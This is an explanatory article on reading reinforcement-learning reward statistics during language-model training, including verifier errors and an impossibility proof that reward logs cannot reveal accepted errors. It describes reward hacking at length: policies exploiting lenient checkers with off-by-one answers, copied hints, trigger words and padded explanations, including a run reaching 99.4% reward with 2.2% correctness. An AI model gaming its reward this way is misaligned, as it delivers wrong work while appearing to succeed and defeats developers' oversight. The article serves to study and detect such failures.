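# Using training-time reward statistics to judge whether a policy has real competence

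## Training runs, rewards and what counts as competence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models now rely on this method to teach mathematics, programming and other skills where a program can check the result.

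At every step of a training run, the software records the average reward, how much the rewards vary, how much probability the model gave to the words it produced, and a dozen other quantities. Engineers watch these numbers to decide whether the run is working. Since training produces them anyway, it is convenient to use them to judge skill as well. Whether a rising reward curve shows rising skill depends on what the reward measures and on what one means by skill.

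### One step of training

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. For example, a policy learning arithmetic might be given a prompt that asks for 127 × 84, with 10,668 in the answer key. A common algorithm for this setting is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Each GRPO step has four parts.

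First the software draws a batch of prompts and samples several responses to each from the current policy. Each sampled response is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one prompt form a *group* of size G. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts per question, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 8 in *SCOPE-RL*. Because sampling is random, the policy may write 10,668 in one rollout and 10,568 in another.

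Each rollout then receives a score, which in the simplest case is 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it does not.

The third part turns rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) uses a group of four rollouts that score 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one rollout in eight is right, the mean drops to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33. The lone success then gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*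 (Lambert, 2025) describes this as a bias that some researchers remove by dropping the division, which makes the policy learn less from a rare success on a hard problem.

Older algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second network to predict the reward and compare each rollout with the prediction. According to Verma, that second network roughly doubles the memory a run needs. Comparing each rollout with the group average instead requires no second network, and it accounts for difficulty because every rollout in the group answers the same question. However, if all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero. The policy learns nothing from such a *silent group*, whether the answers were all right or all wrong.

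Last comes the update. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the algorithm takes the ratio ρ of the token's probability under the policy being updated to its probability under the policy that wrote it, and maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β · KL

The first term raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the rest. Clipping removes any further gain once the ratio has moved more than ε, typically 0.2, in the favoured direction, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model from which training started. Shao and colleagues set its weight β to 0.04. Many later runs leave the term out, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, gives zero as the default.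 The updated policy then generates the next batch of rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, unless the run also scores intermediate steps, a variant that Shao and colleagues tested. When a rollout reaches the correct answer, 10,668, the update therefore raises the probability of everything in it, including any false step. Liu and colleagues start from the observation that a final-answer reward confirms a correct answer but carries no direct information about the steps that led to it.

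### Verifiers, reward models and rubric judges

A *verifier* is an automated check that accepts or rejects a response. For arithmetic, it is a set of rules that extracts the final answer, tidies the notation and compares the result with the answer key. For code, it is usually a test suite. Verifiers make mistakes, even though they look like the safest source of reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of them. A checker that matches strings may reject 0.5 when the key has 1/2, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) lists differences in units as another cause of failure in hand-written rules. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

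The same audit found the opposite fault, a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. It gives full marks to 10,669 as the answer to 127 × 84, which is 10,668. Such cases seem rare in mathematics, where rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Test suites for code more often err by passing incorrect programs.

A *reward model* is a learned model that scores responses in place of a human judge. Developers usually train it on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. It returns a graded score, whereas a verifier returns 1 or 0. Shao and colleagues reasoned that an old reward model may not be good enough once the policy has changed, so in one variant they kept retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs, with a tenth of the data carried over from earlier rounds.

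Medical advice and other open-ended tasks have no answer key. For these tasks, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the reward from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and a formula adds up their weights. As a simple example, a rubric for a multiplication problem might give a weight of 5 to stating 10,668, 2 to showing both partial products, and −1 to containing a false step. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as the share of the total absolute weight that the response earns, and counts a negative criterion as earned when the judge finds it absent. A response with the right answer, no partial products and no false step therefore scores (5 + 1)/8 = 0.75.

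Each verdict in that sum can be wrong. The most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found was a judge giving credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. This error accounted for about a third of the 53,447 credits that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

### The reward and the intended task

The developer wants correct multiplication, but the algorithm receives only a score that stands in for it. This score, whatever its source, is called the *proxy reward*. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how measurements of language models fail, connects this to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

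In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) assume a verifier that never rejects a correct response. Every response is then correct, rejected, or an *accepted error*, which earns reward but fails the intended task. If p_G is the probability of a correct response and p_H is the probability of an accepted error, the average reward is p_G + p_H, and training pushes up this sum. A policy that moves from 60% correct and 5% accepted errors to 50% correct and 25% accepted errors raises its reward from 0.65 to 0.75 while giving fewer correct responses. This is *reward hacking*, in which training raises the proxy reward through accepted errors while performance on the intended task stalls or falls. Moya and colleagues also proved that no analysis of the verifier's own record can reveal accepted errors.

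Reward and competence can diverge in real training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. Under the weak judge, the proxy reward rose sharply while the score from their three-model panel levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the policy had newly learned to satisfy, the share that the panel unanimously rejected grew from 39% to 65%. Under the strong judge, the two scores moved together and the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. Verma reports a run whose training score stayed at 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

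An imperfect proxy can still train a good policy. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of judges, none of which they assumed to be always right. One inexpensive judge produced on average 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each comparison. Judges that agreed more closely with the reference judges did not reliably train better policies. On one medical test, a policy trained with a higher-agreement judge scored 0.37, while one trained with a lower-agreement judge scored 0.46. Frontier models did the final grading and may share some blind spots with the training judges, but the result suggests that a judge's error rate alone does not determine how good the trained policy will be.

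Gupta and Joshi argue more convincingly that the harm from a grading error depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to trigger it. For example, accepting off-by-one answers does little damage until the policy starts to produce them and earns reward for them.

### Competence

High reward and competence are therefore different things, and competence needs its own definition. A policy is competent at multiplying a three-digit number by a two-digit one if it meets three requirements. Its answers must be correct by the standard of the task, regardless of what the checker accepts. It must get them right reliably enough that the next rollout will probably succeed too. Its method must also work on new problems of the same kind, such as 129 × 86.

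The second requirement concerns the *success rate* p, the probability that one rollout on a given prompt earns reward. When the checker is sound, a repeatable skill has p close to 1. The other two requirements concern things that p does not measure.

*Lucky success* is usually not repeatable. Suppose a rollout computes 127 × 80 as 10,150 and 127 × 4 as 518. Both products are wrong, by ten in opposite directions, so they add up to the correct total of 10,668. The verifier gives a reward of 1, and the update reinforces both mistakes. On another attempt, or with one digit changed, the errors would probably not cancel. A policy can also earn the reward by guessing, and how often that works depends on the form of the question. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models the chance that flawed reasoning ends on the right option, which shrinks as the number of wrong options grows.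 A blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, but a guess at an open numerical answer almost never does, so free-form arithmetic is one of the easier cases for judging competence from reward.

Correct answers come with faulty reasoning often enough to matter. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that three frontier models wrote to hard physics questions, and labelled the final answer and the reasoning separately. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a genuine error, about one in six. That figure is best read as an upper bound on the share of correct answers reached by luck, because the researchers marked the first false statement whether or not the answer depended on it. The labels were also hard to agree on, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24.

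Memorised answers meet the first two requirements but not the third. If the policy has met 127 × 84 = 10,668 often enough, in its original training text or over repeated passes through the same prompts, it can reproduce the number without multiplying anything. Its success rate on that prompt is then perfect, but it fails on 129 × 86. Test problems won't expose this if they have also leaked into the training data. Ulurmak and Kurban cite several surveys warning that exposure to a benchmark can make a model appear to generalise better than it does.

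Errors that a checker accepts fail the correctness requirement but can easily meet the other two. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) includes experiments with a checker that accepts any number within a fixed relative error of the true answer. With a 1% tolerance, a policy could replace 127 × 84 with the easier 125 × 85 = 10,625, which is off by 0.4%. This shortcut would earn reward on every attempt, and similar rounding would work on new multiplications, so the policy would have learned a reliable and general method that isn't exact multiplication.

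Whether a right answer reached through flawed steps is a lucky success or an error the verifier accepted depends on what the developer wanted. Gupta and Joshi point out that it is a verifier error if the goal includes valid reasoning. Valid reasoning matters for a model that will have to explain its working to a student, but a calculator only has to return the right number.

### What a run logs

Training software reports most of the following quantities at every step, under names that vary from one library to another.

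| Quantity | What it is |
|---|---|
| Mean reward | The average proxy reward over the batch; with a 1-or-0 verifier, the share of rollouts it accepts |
| Reward spread within groups | The standard deviation of rewards among rollouts for the same prompt, averaged over prompts |
| Share of silent groups | The fraction of groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward |
| Policy entropy | How spread out the policy's probabilities for the next token are, averaged over the tokens it writes |
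| Divergence from the starting model | The average KL divergence between the policy and its reference model |
| Response length | The average number of tokens per rollout, often with the share that hit the length limit |
| Held-out score | Performance on problems kept out of training, measured at intervals |

The name "reward_std" can be misleading, because in Hugging Face's trainer it is the spread of rewards over the full batch. If a batch has two equal groups, one all right and one all wrong, the batch spread is 0.5, which looks healthy, but the policy learns nothing because the rewards within each group are identical. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for image-generating models trained in a similar way, defines the average spread within groups separately and treats a decline in it as an early warning that more groups will soon have identical rewards. Hugging Face's trainer logs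 the KL figure only when β is above zero, so it may be missing.

Response length can explain a reward when nothing else in the table does. Verma's first run on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, capped responses at 256 tokens, which cut off every rollout before the answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 3% of rollouts ran over, and the reward reached 2.96 out of a maximum near 3. The cap caused the low scores in the first run, so they can't be used to judge the model's arithmetic.

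The held-out score is the only entry that directly measures performance on fresh problems, so it can reveal memorised answers if those problems really are new. It still depends on the grader being correct, because if the same off-by-one checker grades the held-out set, it will accept 10,669 there too.

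## What the reward record cannot reveal

For the question 127 × 84, the off-by-one checker gives both 10,668 and 10,669 a reward of 1. The training software calculates the advantages, the update and the logged averages from that reward, so none of them indicates which answer was right. Moya and colleagues proved that the same is true of everything a run could log.

### One record, two standards of correctness

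The proof assumes, as before, that the verifier never rejects a correct response, and also that the verifier stays fixed during training. The record contains every prompt, response and reward so far, the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and anything that can be calculated from these. Moya and colleagues defined it this broadly so that poor logging could not explain the result.

Suppose two developers train the same model with the same checker and the same random seed. The first is satisfied with any answer within one of the true product, so by her standard every accepted answer is correct. The second needs exact products, so by his standard 10,669 is an accepted error. At the first step, both runs draw the same prompts, sample the same responses, and receive the same rewards and policy update. The policies therefore remain identical at every later step, and the two runs produce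 identical reward records.

Now add a monitor, a program that reads the record and raises an alarm if it finds signs of accepted errors. It reads the same record in both runs and gives the same output. An alarm would be false for the first developer, and silence would be a miss for the second. If the seeds vary, the same argument holds for each seed, so averaging over them gives

P(alarm | accepted errors exist) = P(alarm | none exist)

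The left side is the monitor's detection rate and the right side is its false-alarm rate. A monitor that catches the second developer's problem 90% of the time also raises a false alarm for the first developer 90% of the time. More training steps or more queries to the same checker don't help, because they add the same entries to both records.

Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, the reward record doesn't show which ones. Let R be 1 for accepted responses and 0 for rejected ones, and let c be 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest. Moya and colleagues compare c with R − c, which swaps right and wrong among the accepted responses. Under c, 10,668 is correct and 10,669 is an accepted error, and the reverse is true under R − c. Both standards fit the verifier and produce the same record, so the monitor labels a given answer the same way under both and is right under exactly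 one. Its error probabilities under the two standards add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

The swap also defeats any automatic correction that uses only the record, because an update that makes accepted errors rarer under c makes correct answers rarer under R − c. This applies to the KL penalty, which does not depend on whether the policy moves towards correct answers. Moya and colleagues show that in a run that starts at the reference model with average reward p₀, a penalty of weight β keeps the divergence below (1 − p₀)/β. The probability of accepted errors can then change by at most the square root of half the divergence. With p₀ = 0.6 and β = 0.04, the divergence can reach 10, and the bound on the change in probability is above 2, so it rules nothing out. Raising β to 20 would limit the change to 10 percentage points, but it would also limit any gain in correct answers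 to 10 points.

### When accepted errors multiply

Accepted errors do little harm while they are rare, but they matter if training makes them more common. The average reward is p = p_G + p_H. The *hacked share*, q = p_H/p, is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong.

In the simplest case, one prompt has three possible responses (one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected), and training adjusts a separate score for each. If p_H and p_G are the probabilities of the two accepted responses and p is their sum, the logarithm of p_H/p_G changes at the rate (1 − p)(p_H − p_G), so the ratio shifts further towards whichever accepted response is already more common. If the policy writes 10,669 in 40% of rollouts and 10,668 in 30%, training moves it towards 10,669, even though both receive the same reward.

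In a neural network all responses share parameters, so making one more likely changes the others too. For each group of responses, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely fastest. With G for correct responses, H for accepted errors and N for rejected responses, Moya and colleagues prove that the hacked share grows exactly when

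(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term, called *hack bias*, is never negative, and it grows with q because accepted errors make up a fraction q of the responses that training reinforces. The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. In arithmetic, learning to estimate the size of a product might make it positive, since estimation helps the policy pass a tolerant checker without exact calculation. Learning to carry digits properly should make it negative.

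In one setting of a simulated problem with known gradients, leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4q, where q is the initial hacked share. The two terms opposed each other, so the hacked share would grow only if it began above 0.25. When q was 0.1, reward and correctness rose together. At 0.3, correctness rose at first and then fell while reward kept climbing, and at 0.5, correctness fell throughout. Moya and colleagues then held the starting reward and the 0.3 share constant and changed only the features of the rejected responses. In one version correctness began to fall early in training, and in another it never fell. Even knowing the initial hacked share would therefore not have been enough to predict the outcome.

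Correctness can rise even as the hacked share grows, where the hacked share is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. A policy that goes from 40% correct and 10% accepted errors to 60% and 30% has improved, although its hacked share has risen from a fifth to a third. If p is the acceptance rate, q is the hacked share, and dots mark rates of change, correctness falls when pq̇ > (1 − q)ṗ, meaning the growing hacked share reduces correctness more than rising acceptance increases it. Neither a growing hacked share nor this inequality can serve as a warning, because checking either requires sorting accepted responses into right and wrong.

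With the flawed checkers people use in practice, wrong programs that pass also need not become more common during training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small code models for 400 steps on short Python problems whose original tests, about three per problem, let some wrong programs through. Zhang used a larger test suite to flag programs that had passed only because the original tests were weak, though inspection found real bugs in only about half of them. The frequency of flagged programs stayed flat in two model families and fell in a third. In the main family, they inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, yet on held-out problems the policy finished only 0.20 points behind one trained on the larger suite. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have preserved existing mistakes rather than taught the models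 to exploit the tests. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and longer or larger runs could turn out differently.

At the other extreme, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* includes arithmetic runs in which the checker accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", models opened with it and mostly reasoned correctly, but their accuracy levelled off below that of a clean run. When it was "python", they wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output, and Gupta and Joshi report 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Trigger phrases usually faded if they were rare at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers. That fits the growth condition, in which a small hacked share gives little hack bias, so negative leakage can outweigh it.

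### A run with 99.4% reward and 2.2% correctness

Moya and colleagues also tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave a six-digit string and a replacement rule, for example that 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21. Under this rule, the correct answer for 112122 is 121221122121. The verifier checked only the last two digits, so it accepted any other twelve-digit string of 1s and 2s that ended in 21. Every prompt also included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so a model that copied the hint earned the reward.

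Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses, with five random seeds. In a second set of runs, they added a correction based on audits, which show whether an accepted response is correct. The table gives average results on test prompts.

| Policy | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
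|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted response audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted responses audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The policies in the second and fourth rows earn almost the same average reward, but one is nearly always wrong and the other is nearly always right. Someone watching only the reward curve would have called both runs a success.

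The correction uses the audited errors to estimate the parameter direction that makes accepted errors more likely. It removes the component along the reward gradient, then moves the parameters against the remainder. To a first approximation, this leaves the average reward unchanged, so any probability that accepted errors lose goes to correct answers. When the audits cover a quarter of accepted responses, the correction weights each error found by four to account for those missed. This version needed about 72 correctness labels per run.

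Removing the part along the reward gradient mattered less than the labels. With full auditing, a simpler correction that skipped this step finished at 98.4% correct, slightly above the 97.2% in the table. The version with this step was ahead early, at 85.0% against 65.6% after five rounds.

This experiment shows how completely reward and correctness can diverge, but it gives little evidence of how often they do, because the researchers had taught the model to copy hints, put a hint in every prompt and started from a policy whose accepted errors already outnumbered its correct answers. A second starting mixture gave the same pattern, with 98.8% acceptance and 0.5% correctness after GRPO.

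### How far the result reaches

The impossibility proof covers every standard of correctness consistent with the verifier, including one under which 127 × 84 is 10,669. Anyone who can multiply can rule out that standard, and the proof then no longer applies to this answer. Moya and colleagues state that their result concerns only methods that must work under every such standard using the record alone. The record includes the responses, so a person or language model that reads them and knows the task is not bound by the result, even without extra data.

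The result is almost obvious, because numbers calculated from a reward cannot contain more information about correctness than the reward does. It is still useful, because it means that no cleverer statistic or more detailed log could replace knowledge of the task. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) is consistent with this result. Its method groups responses by the gradients they produce, which are in the record, but someone has to inspect a few responses from each group to determine which group is cheating.

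Task knowledge can take forms other than an answer key. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* uses puzzles in which a model must infer a general rule from examples. A genuine rule still works on a logically equivalent restatement of the puzzle, but a shortcut fails. In controlled training, a verifier that checked only the original examples produced shortcuts, and one that also required answers to work on the restated puzzle eliminated them.

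Developers can also study the verifier before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered. One flawed verifier rewarded any explanation whose cited features were enough to settle the decision, even if some of them were unnecessary. In tests before training, it scored the worse of two explanations higher about 21% of the time and gave scores that were too high on average. During training, the policy added unnecessary features to its explanations. Its final score from the verifier was 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Across several verifiers, the tests before training predicted the kind of failure, though the size of the damage varied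 between replications.

Reward statistics can therefore still be evidence when information from outside the run shows how to interpret them. If audits of earlier runs show that a sudden drop in response length usually accompanies cheating, a similar drop in a new run is a reason to suspect cheating there too. A monitor based on such audits could do much better than chance on the tasks people actually train on and still fail in the worst case covered by the proof.

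The impossibility result holds for any training algorithm that gets information about correctness only through the verifier. It still holds if the verifier rejects some correct answers, as real verifiers do, because this only adds to the standards of correctness that the monitor has to tell apart. It does not cover runs where better tests are added halfway through, because those tests bring in new information about correctness. The growth condition, by contrast, assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, which real training only approximates.

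### An earlier proof about corrupted rewards

The swapping argument goes back to work on reinforcement learning in general. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent whose observed reward may differ from the true one. In the paper's example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. The robot might suspect that the shower reward is false and bake cakes instead, but from its own observations, the cake reward could equally be the false one.

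To prove this, they replace every true reward r, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − r and adjust the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards over t steps add up to t across the two, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other. It follows that every agent's worst-case shortfall from the best possible result is at least half that of the worst agent. Moya and colleagues similarly swap right and wrong answers, and apply the argument to someone monitoring a training run.

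Knowing that corruption is rare is not enough to solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with at most two corrupt states in which even an agent that reasons carefully about possible corruption loses almost all the available reward. The corrupt state can look better than every other state, and the agent then stays there.

They also prove when an agent can learn the true reward. It must be able to observe each state's reward either from a state known to be uncorrupted or, if at most k states are corrupt, from more than 2k different states, so that a majority vote is right. For example, the robot could leave the shower and ask someone in the kitchen whether showering has any value. An audit serves the same purpose in a training run. The majority vote also needs outside knowledge, because the agent cannot work out k from the observed rewards alone.

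## Reading the mean and variance of reward

Most people watching a training run look first at the mean reward and then at the variance. When a verifier returns only 1 or 0, the variance may add no information beyond the mean. If the verifier accepts 70% of the rollouts in a batch, the variance of the whole batch is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and it is the same for every policy with a mean reward of 0.7.

When rewards are 1 or 0, the full-batch "reward_std" that Hugging Face's trainer logs is redundant because the mean reward determines it. An older version of the documentation uses the same label for the average standard deviation within groups, which the mean does not determine, so two charts titled "reward_std" can show different quantities.

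### Two sources of variance

Rewards in a batch vary because the policy may succeed on one attempt at a prompt and fail on the next, and because some prompts are harder than others. Let p be the success rate on one prompt and m the average of p over all prompts, which is the mean reward. Repeated attempts at one prompt have variance p(1 − p), or p − p², and the average of this over prompts is m minus the average of p². The variance of p across prompts is the average of p² minus m². When we add the two, the average of p² cancels and leaves m − m², so

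m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across prompts

The left side is the variance of reward across the whole batch. The first term on the right measures inconsistency on the same prompt, and the second measures how much success rates differ between prompts. The second term does not measure epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge), because prompts can differ in difficulty even when we know every success rate exactly.

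Both terms can be estimated from a run's log. If k of the G rollouts in a group earn reward, then k(G − k)/(G(G − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p) for that prompt, which follows from a lemma in *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026). Averaging this estimate over groups gives the first term, and subtracting that average from m(1 − m) gives the second. Dividing by G² instead, as an ordinary population variance does, makes the first term too small by a fraction 1/G. With groups of eight, this would count an eighth of the inconsistency as variation between prompts.

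### Four policies with a mean reward of 0.5

The split helps tell some policies apart, but not the ones that matter most for judging competence. Four policies, each with a mean reward of 0.5, illustrate this.

The *specialist* always solves half of its multiplication prompts and always fails the other half. The *exploiter* gives an answer that is one too high on every prompt. Its checker has the off-by-one fault, which affects only answers of 10,000 or more. Half the prompts have answers that large, so the exploiter always earns reward on those prompts and never on the rest.

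The *erratic solver* answers yes-or-no questions about products, such as whether 127 × 84 is more than 10,700. It uses a sound method but makes errors so often that it gets each question right half the time. The *guesser* picks yes or no at random.

| Policy | Average of p(1 − p) | Variance of p across prompts | Silent groups when G = 8 | Truly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 0.25 | 100% | 50% |
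| Exploiter | 0 | 0.25 | 100% | 0% |
| Erratic solver | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8% | 50% |
| Guesser | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8% | 50% |

The split separates the specialist from the erratic solver, which is useful because the specialist is reliable on half its prompts and the erratic solver is reliable on none. However, the specialist and the exploiter have identical reward statistics, even though the specialist is right half the time and the exploiter is never right. The erratic solver and the guesser also have matching statistics, although only the erratic solver has a method that further training could make reliable. Sampling each prompt many more times would not separate either pair, because both policies in each pair earn reward at the same rate.

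Real sets of prompts usually fall between these extremes. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the mean is again 0.5, inconsistency accounts for two thirds of the variance, and differences between prompts account for the rest.

### How often groups go silent

A group is silent when all its rollouts succeed, which happens with probability p^G, or when all of them fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a silent group is therefore

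p^G + (1 − p)^G

With G = 8 and p = 0.5, the expected share of silent groups is 0.8%. It rises to 66% at a success rate of either 5% or 95%. A high share can therefore mean that the policy fails nearly everything or that it solves nearly everything, so it helps to log all-accepted and all-rejected groups separately.

The share also depends on the group size. A prompt with a 20% success rate produces a silent group 41% of the time when G = 4 but only 3% of the time when G = 16. Raising G between two runs can make the second look healthier even if the policy is the same.

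Silent groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, each of which Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would be silent, and with groups of 64, 17% would be. Ellison and colleagues found that about 54% of groups were silent in training runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics when they drew prompts uniformly.

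Successful training can raise the share of silent groups. In Bay and Yearick's simulated run with 6,000 prompts, this share climbed towards 1 as the policy mastered the prompts. Ellison and colleagues give the example of a prompt whose success rate rises from 0.55 to 0.92. With G = 8, its chance of producing a silent group rises from about 1% to 51%, so within-group variance falls while the policy improves.

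### Within-group variance measures the learning signal

Variance within a group has a precise meaning in GRPO. Suppose k of a group's G rollouts earn reward. The standard deviation of the group's rewards is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ, and each unrewarded one gets −(k/G)/σ. Let s₊ be the average gradient of the log-probability over rewarded rollouts, and s₋ the same average over unrewarded ones. Weighting each rollout's gradient by its advantage and averaging over the group gives

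step = [k(G − k)/(G²σ)] · (s₊ − s₋) = σ(s₊ − s₋)

The last step works because k(G − k)/G² is σ². Bay and Yearick call the result the *group-standard-deviation identity*. Under this identity, the update moves the policy from what earned no reward towards what did, by an amount proportional to the standard deviation, σ. They call σ the length of the update, but "multiplier" is safer because the length also depends on how much the two average gradients differ. The identity assumes rewards of 1 or 0 and applies to the first update on a fresh batch, ignoring clipping and any KL penalty.

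With eight rollouts, σ is 0.5 when four succeed, 0.33 when one succeeds, and zero when all succeed or all fail. A lone success gets a large advantage, but its group still changes the policy less than an evenly split group does. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the multiplier becomes σ², which is 0.25 for the even split and 0.11 for the lone success. Dividing therefore reduces the ratio between the two groups' multipliers from 2.3 to 1.5.

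This explains why variance is a poor measure of skill. The multiplier is zero both for a prompt the policy has mastered and for one it can't do at all. The direction of the update depends on which responses earned reward, and s₊ averages over all of them, including wrong ones the checker accepted. If the off-by-one checker accepts four rollouts that give the wrong answer 10,669 and rejects the other four, σ is 0.5, just as it would be if the accepted answers were correct. The high variance then shows only that the update is strong, even though it moves the policy towards a wrong answer.

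The amount of signal can also change a lot with little effect on skill. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) uses a smaller model's answers to predict which prompts will produce a mix of successes and failures. Over sixteen runs per method, these predictions cut silent groups in the first ten steps by 55% compared with the same prompt selector without them. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose by only 0.68 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 3.5. More signal sometimes helps. When Ellison and colleagues favoured prompts that a short trial run suggested would soon give mixed results, the share of groups with some variance rose from 45.8% to 60.7%, and accuracy rose from 37.7% to 39.5%.

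OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide also treats variation as a condition for training. It advises developers to check beforehand that a model scores between the minimum and the maximum, because a model at either limit can't benefit from the method. The guide separately requires tasks that a model can't pass by guessing, which is necessary because the guesser in the table above easily meets the first condition.

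### How filtering distorts the logged mean

A group whose responses all get the same reward contributes nothing to the update, so some algorithms discard it. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a widely used variant of GRPO, generates extra groups and keeps only those with at least one success and one failure. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, does the same. It samples up to twelve times as many prompts as it needs, generates 16 responses to each, and keeps groups whose rewards have a standard deviation above a tiny threshold.

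If the software calculates the mean reward from the groups it keeps, that mean no longer shows how often the policy succeeds. For a prompt with success rate p, the average reward in the remaining groups is

(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

| True success rate | Silent groups when G = 8 | Mean reward in remaining groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.3% | 0.149 |
| 20% | 16.8% | 0.240 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.500 |
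| 80% | 16.8% | 0.760 |
| 95% | 66.3% | 0.851 |
| 99% | 92.3% | 0.871 |

Every group in the last column has a mean of at most 0.875, because it must contain at least one failure in eight. A policy that improves from 95% to 99% on a prompt cuts its failure rate by four fifths, but the filtered mean rises by only 0.02.

The distortion is larger when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a policy always solves 60% of its prompts and solves the others half the time. Its true mean reward is 0.8, but the filter removes the prompts it always solves and leaves a mean of 0.5. If training raises the share it always solves to 90%, and it still solves the rest half the time, the true mean rises to 0.95 but the filtered mean stays at 0.5, so the run would appear to have stalled.

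A reliable exploit disappears from the filtered mean in the same way. Once every rollout for 127 × 84 gives 10,669 and the faulty checker accepts it, the rewards have no variance and the filter drops the group. The update then neither reinforces nor corrects the error on that prompt. An engineer who looks only at the groups used for training might never see the most consistent exploits.

These discarded groups make up a large part of a run. When Sha and colleagues trained with DAPO's filter, each run generated an average of 8,256 responses, of which 3,325 were in silent groups and only 3,840 were used in updates. Calculating the mean before filtering avoids the distortion, but it doesn't undo the effect of a selector like ThinkPrior, which pulls the mean towards the middle by choosing prompts that are likely to give mixed results. For runs that use such a selector, a fixed set of prompts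 chosen in advance is a better way to measure progress.

### A test with image generators

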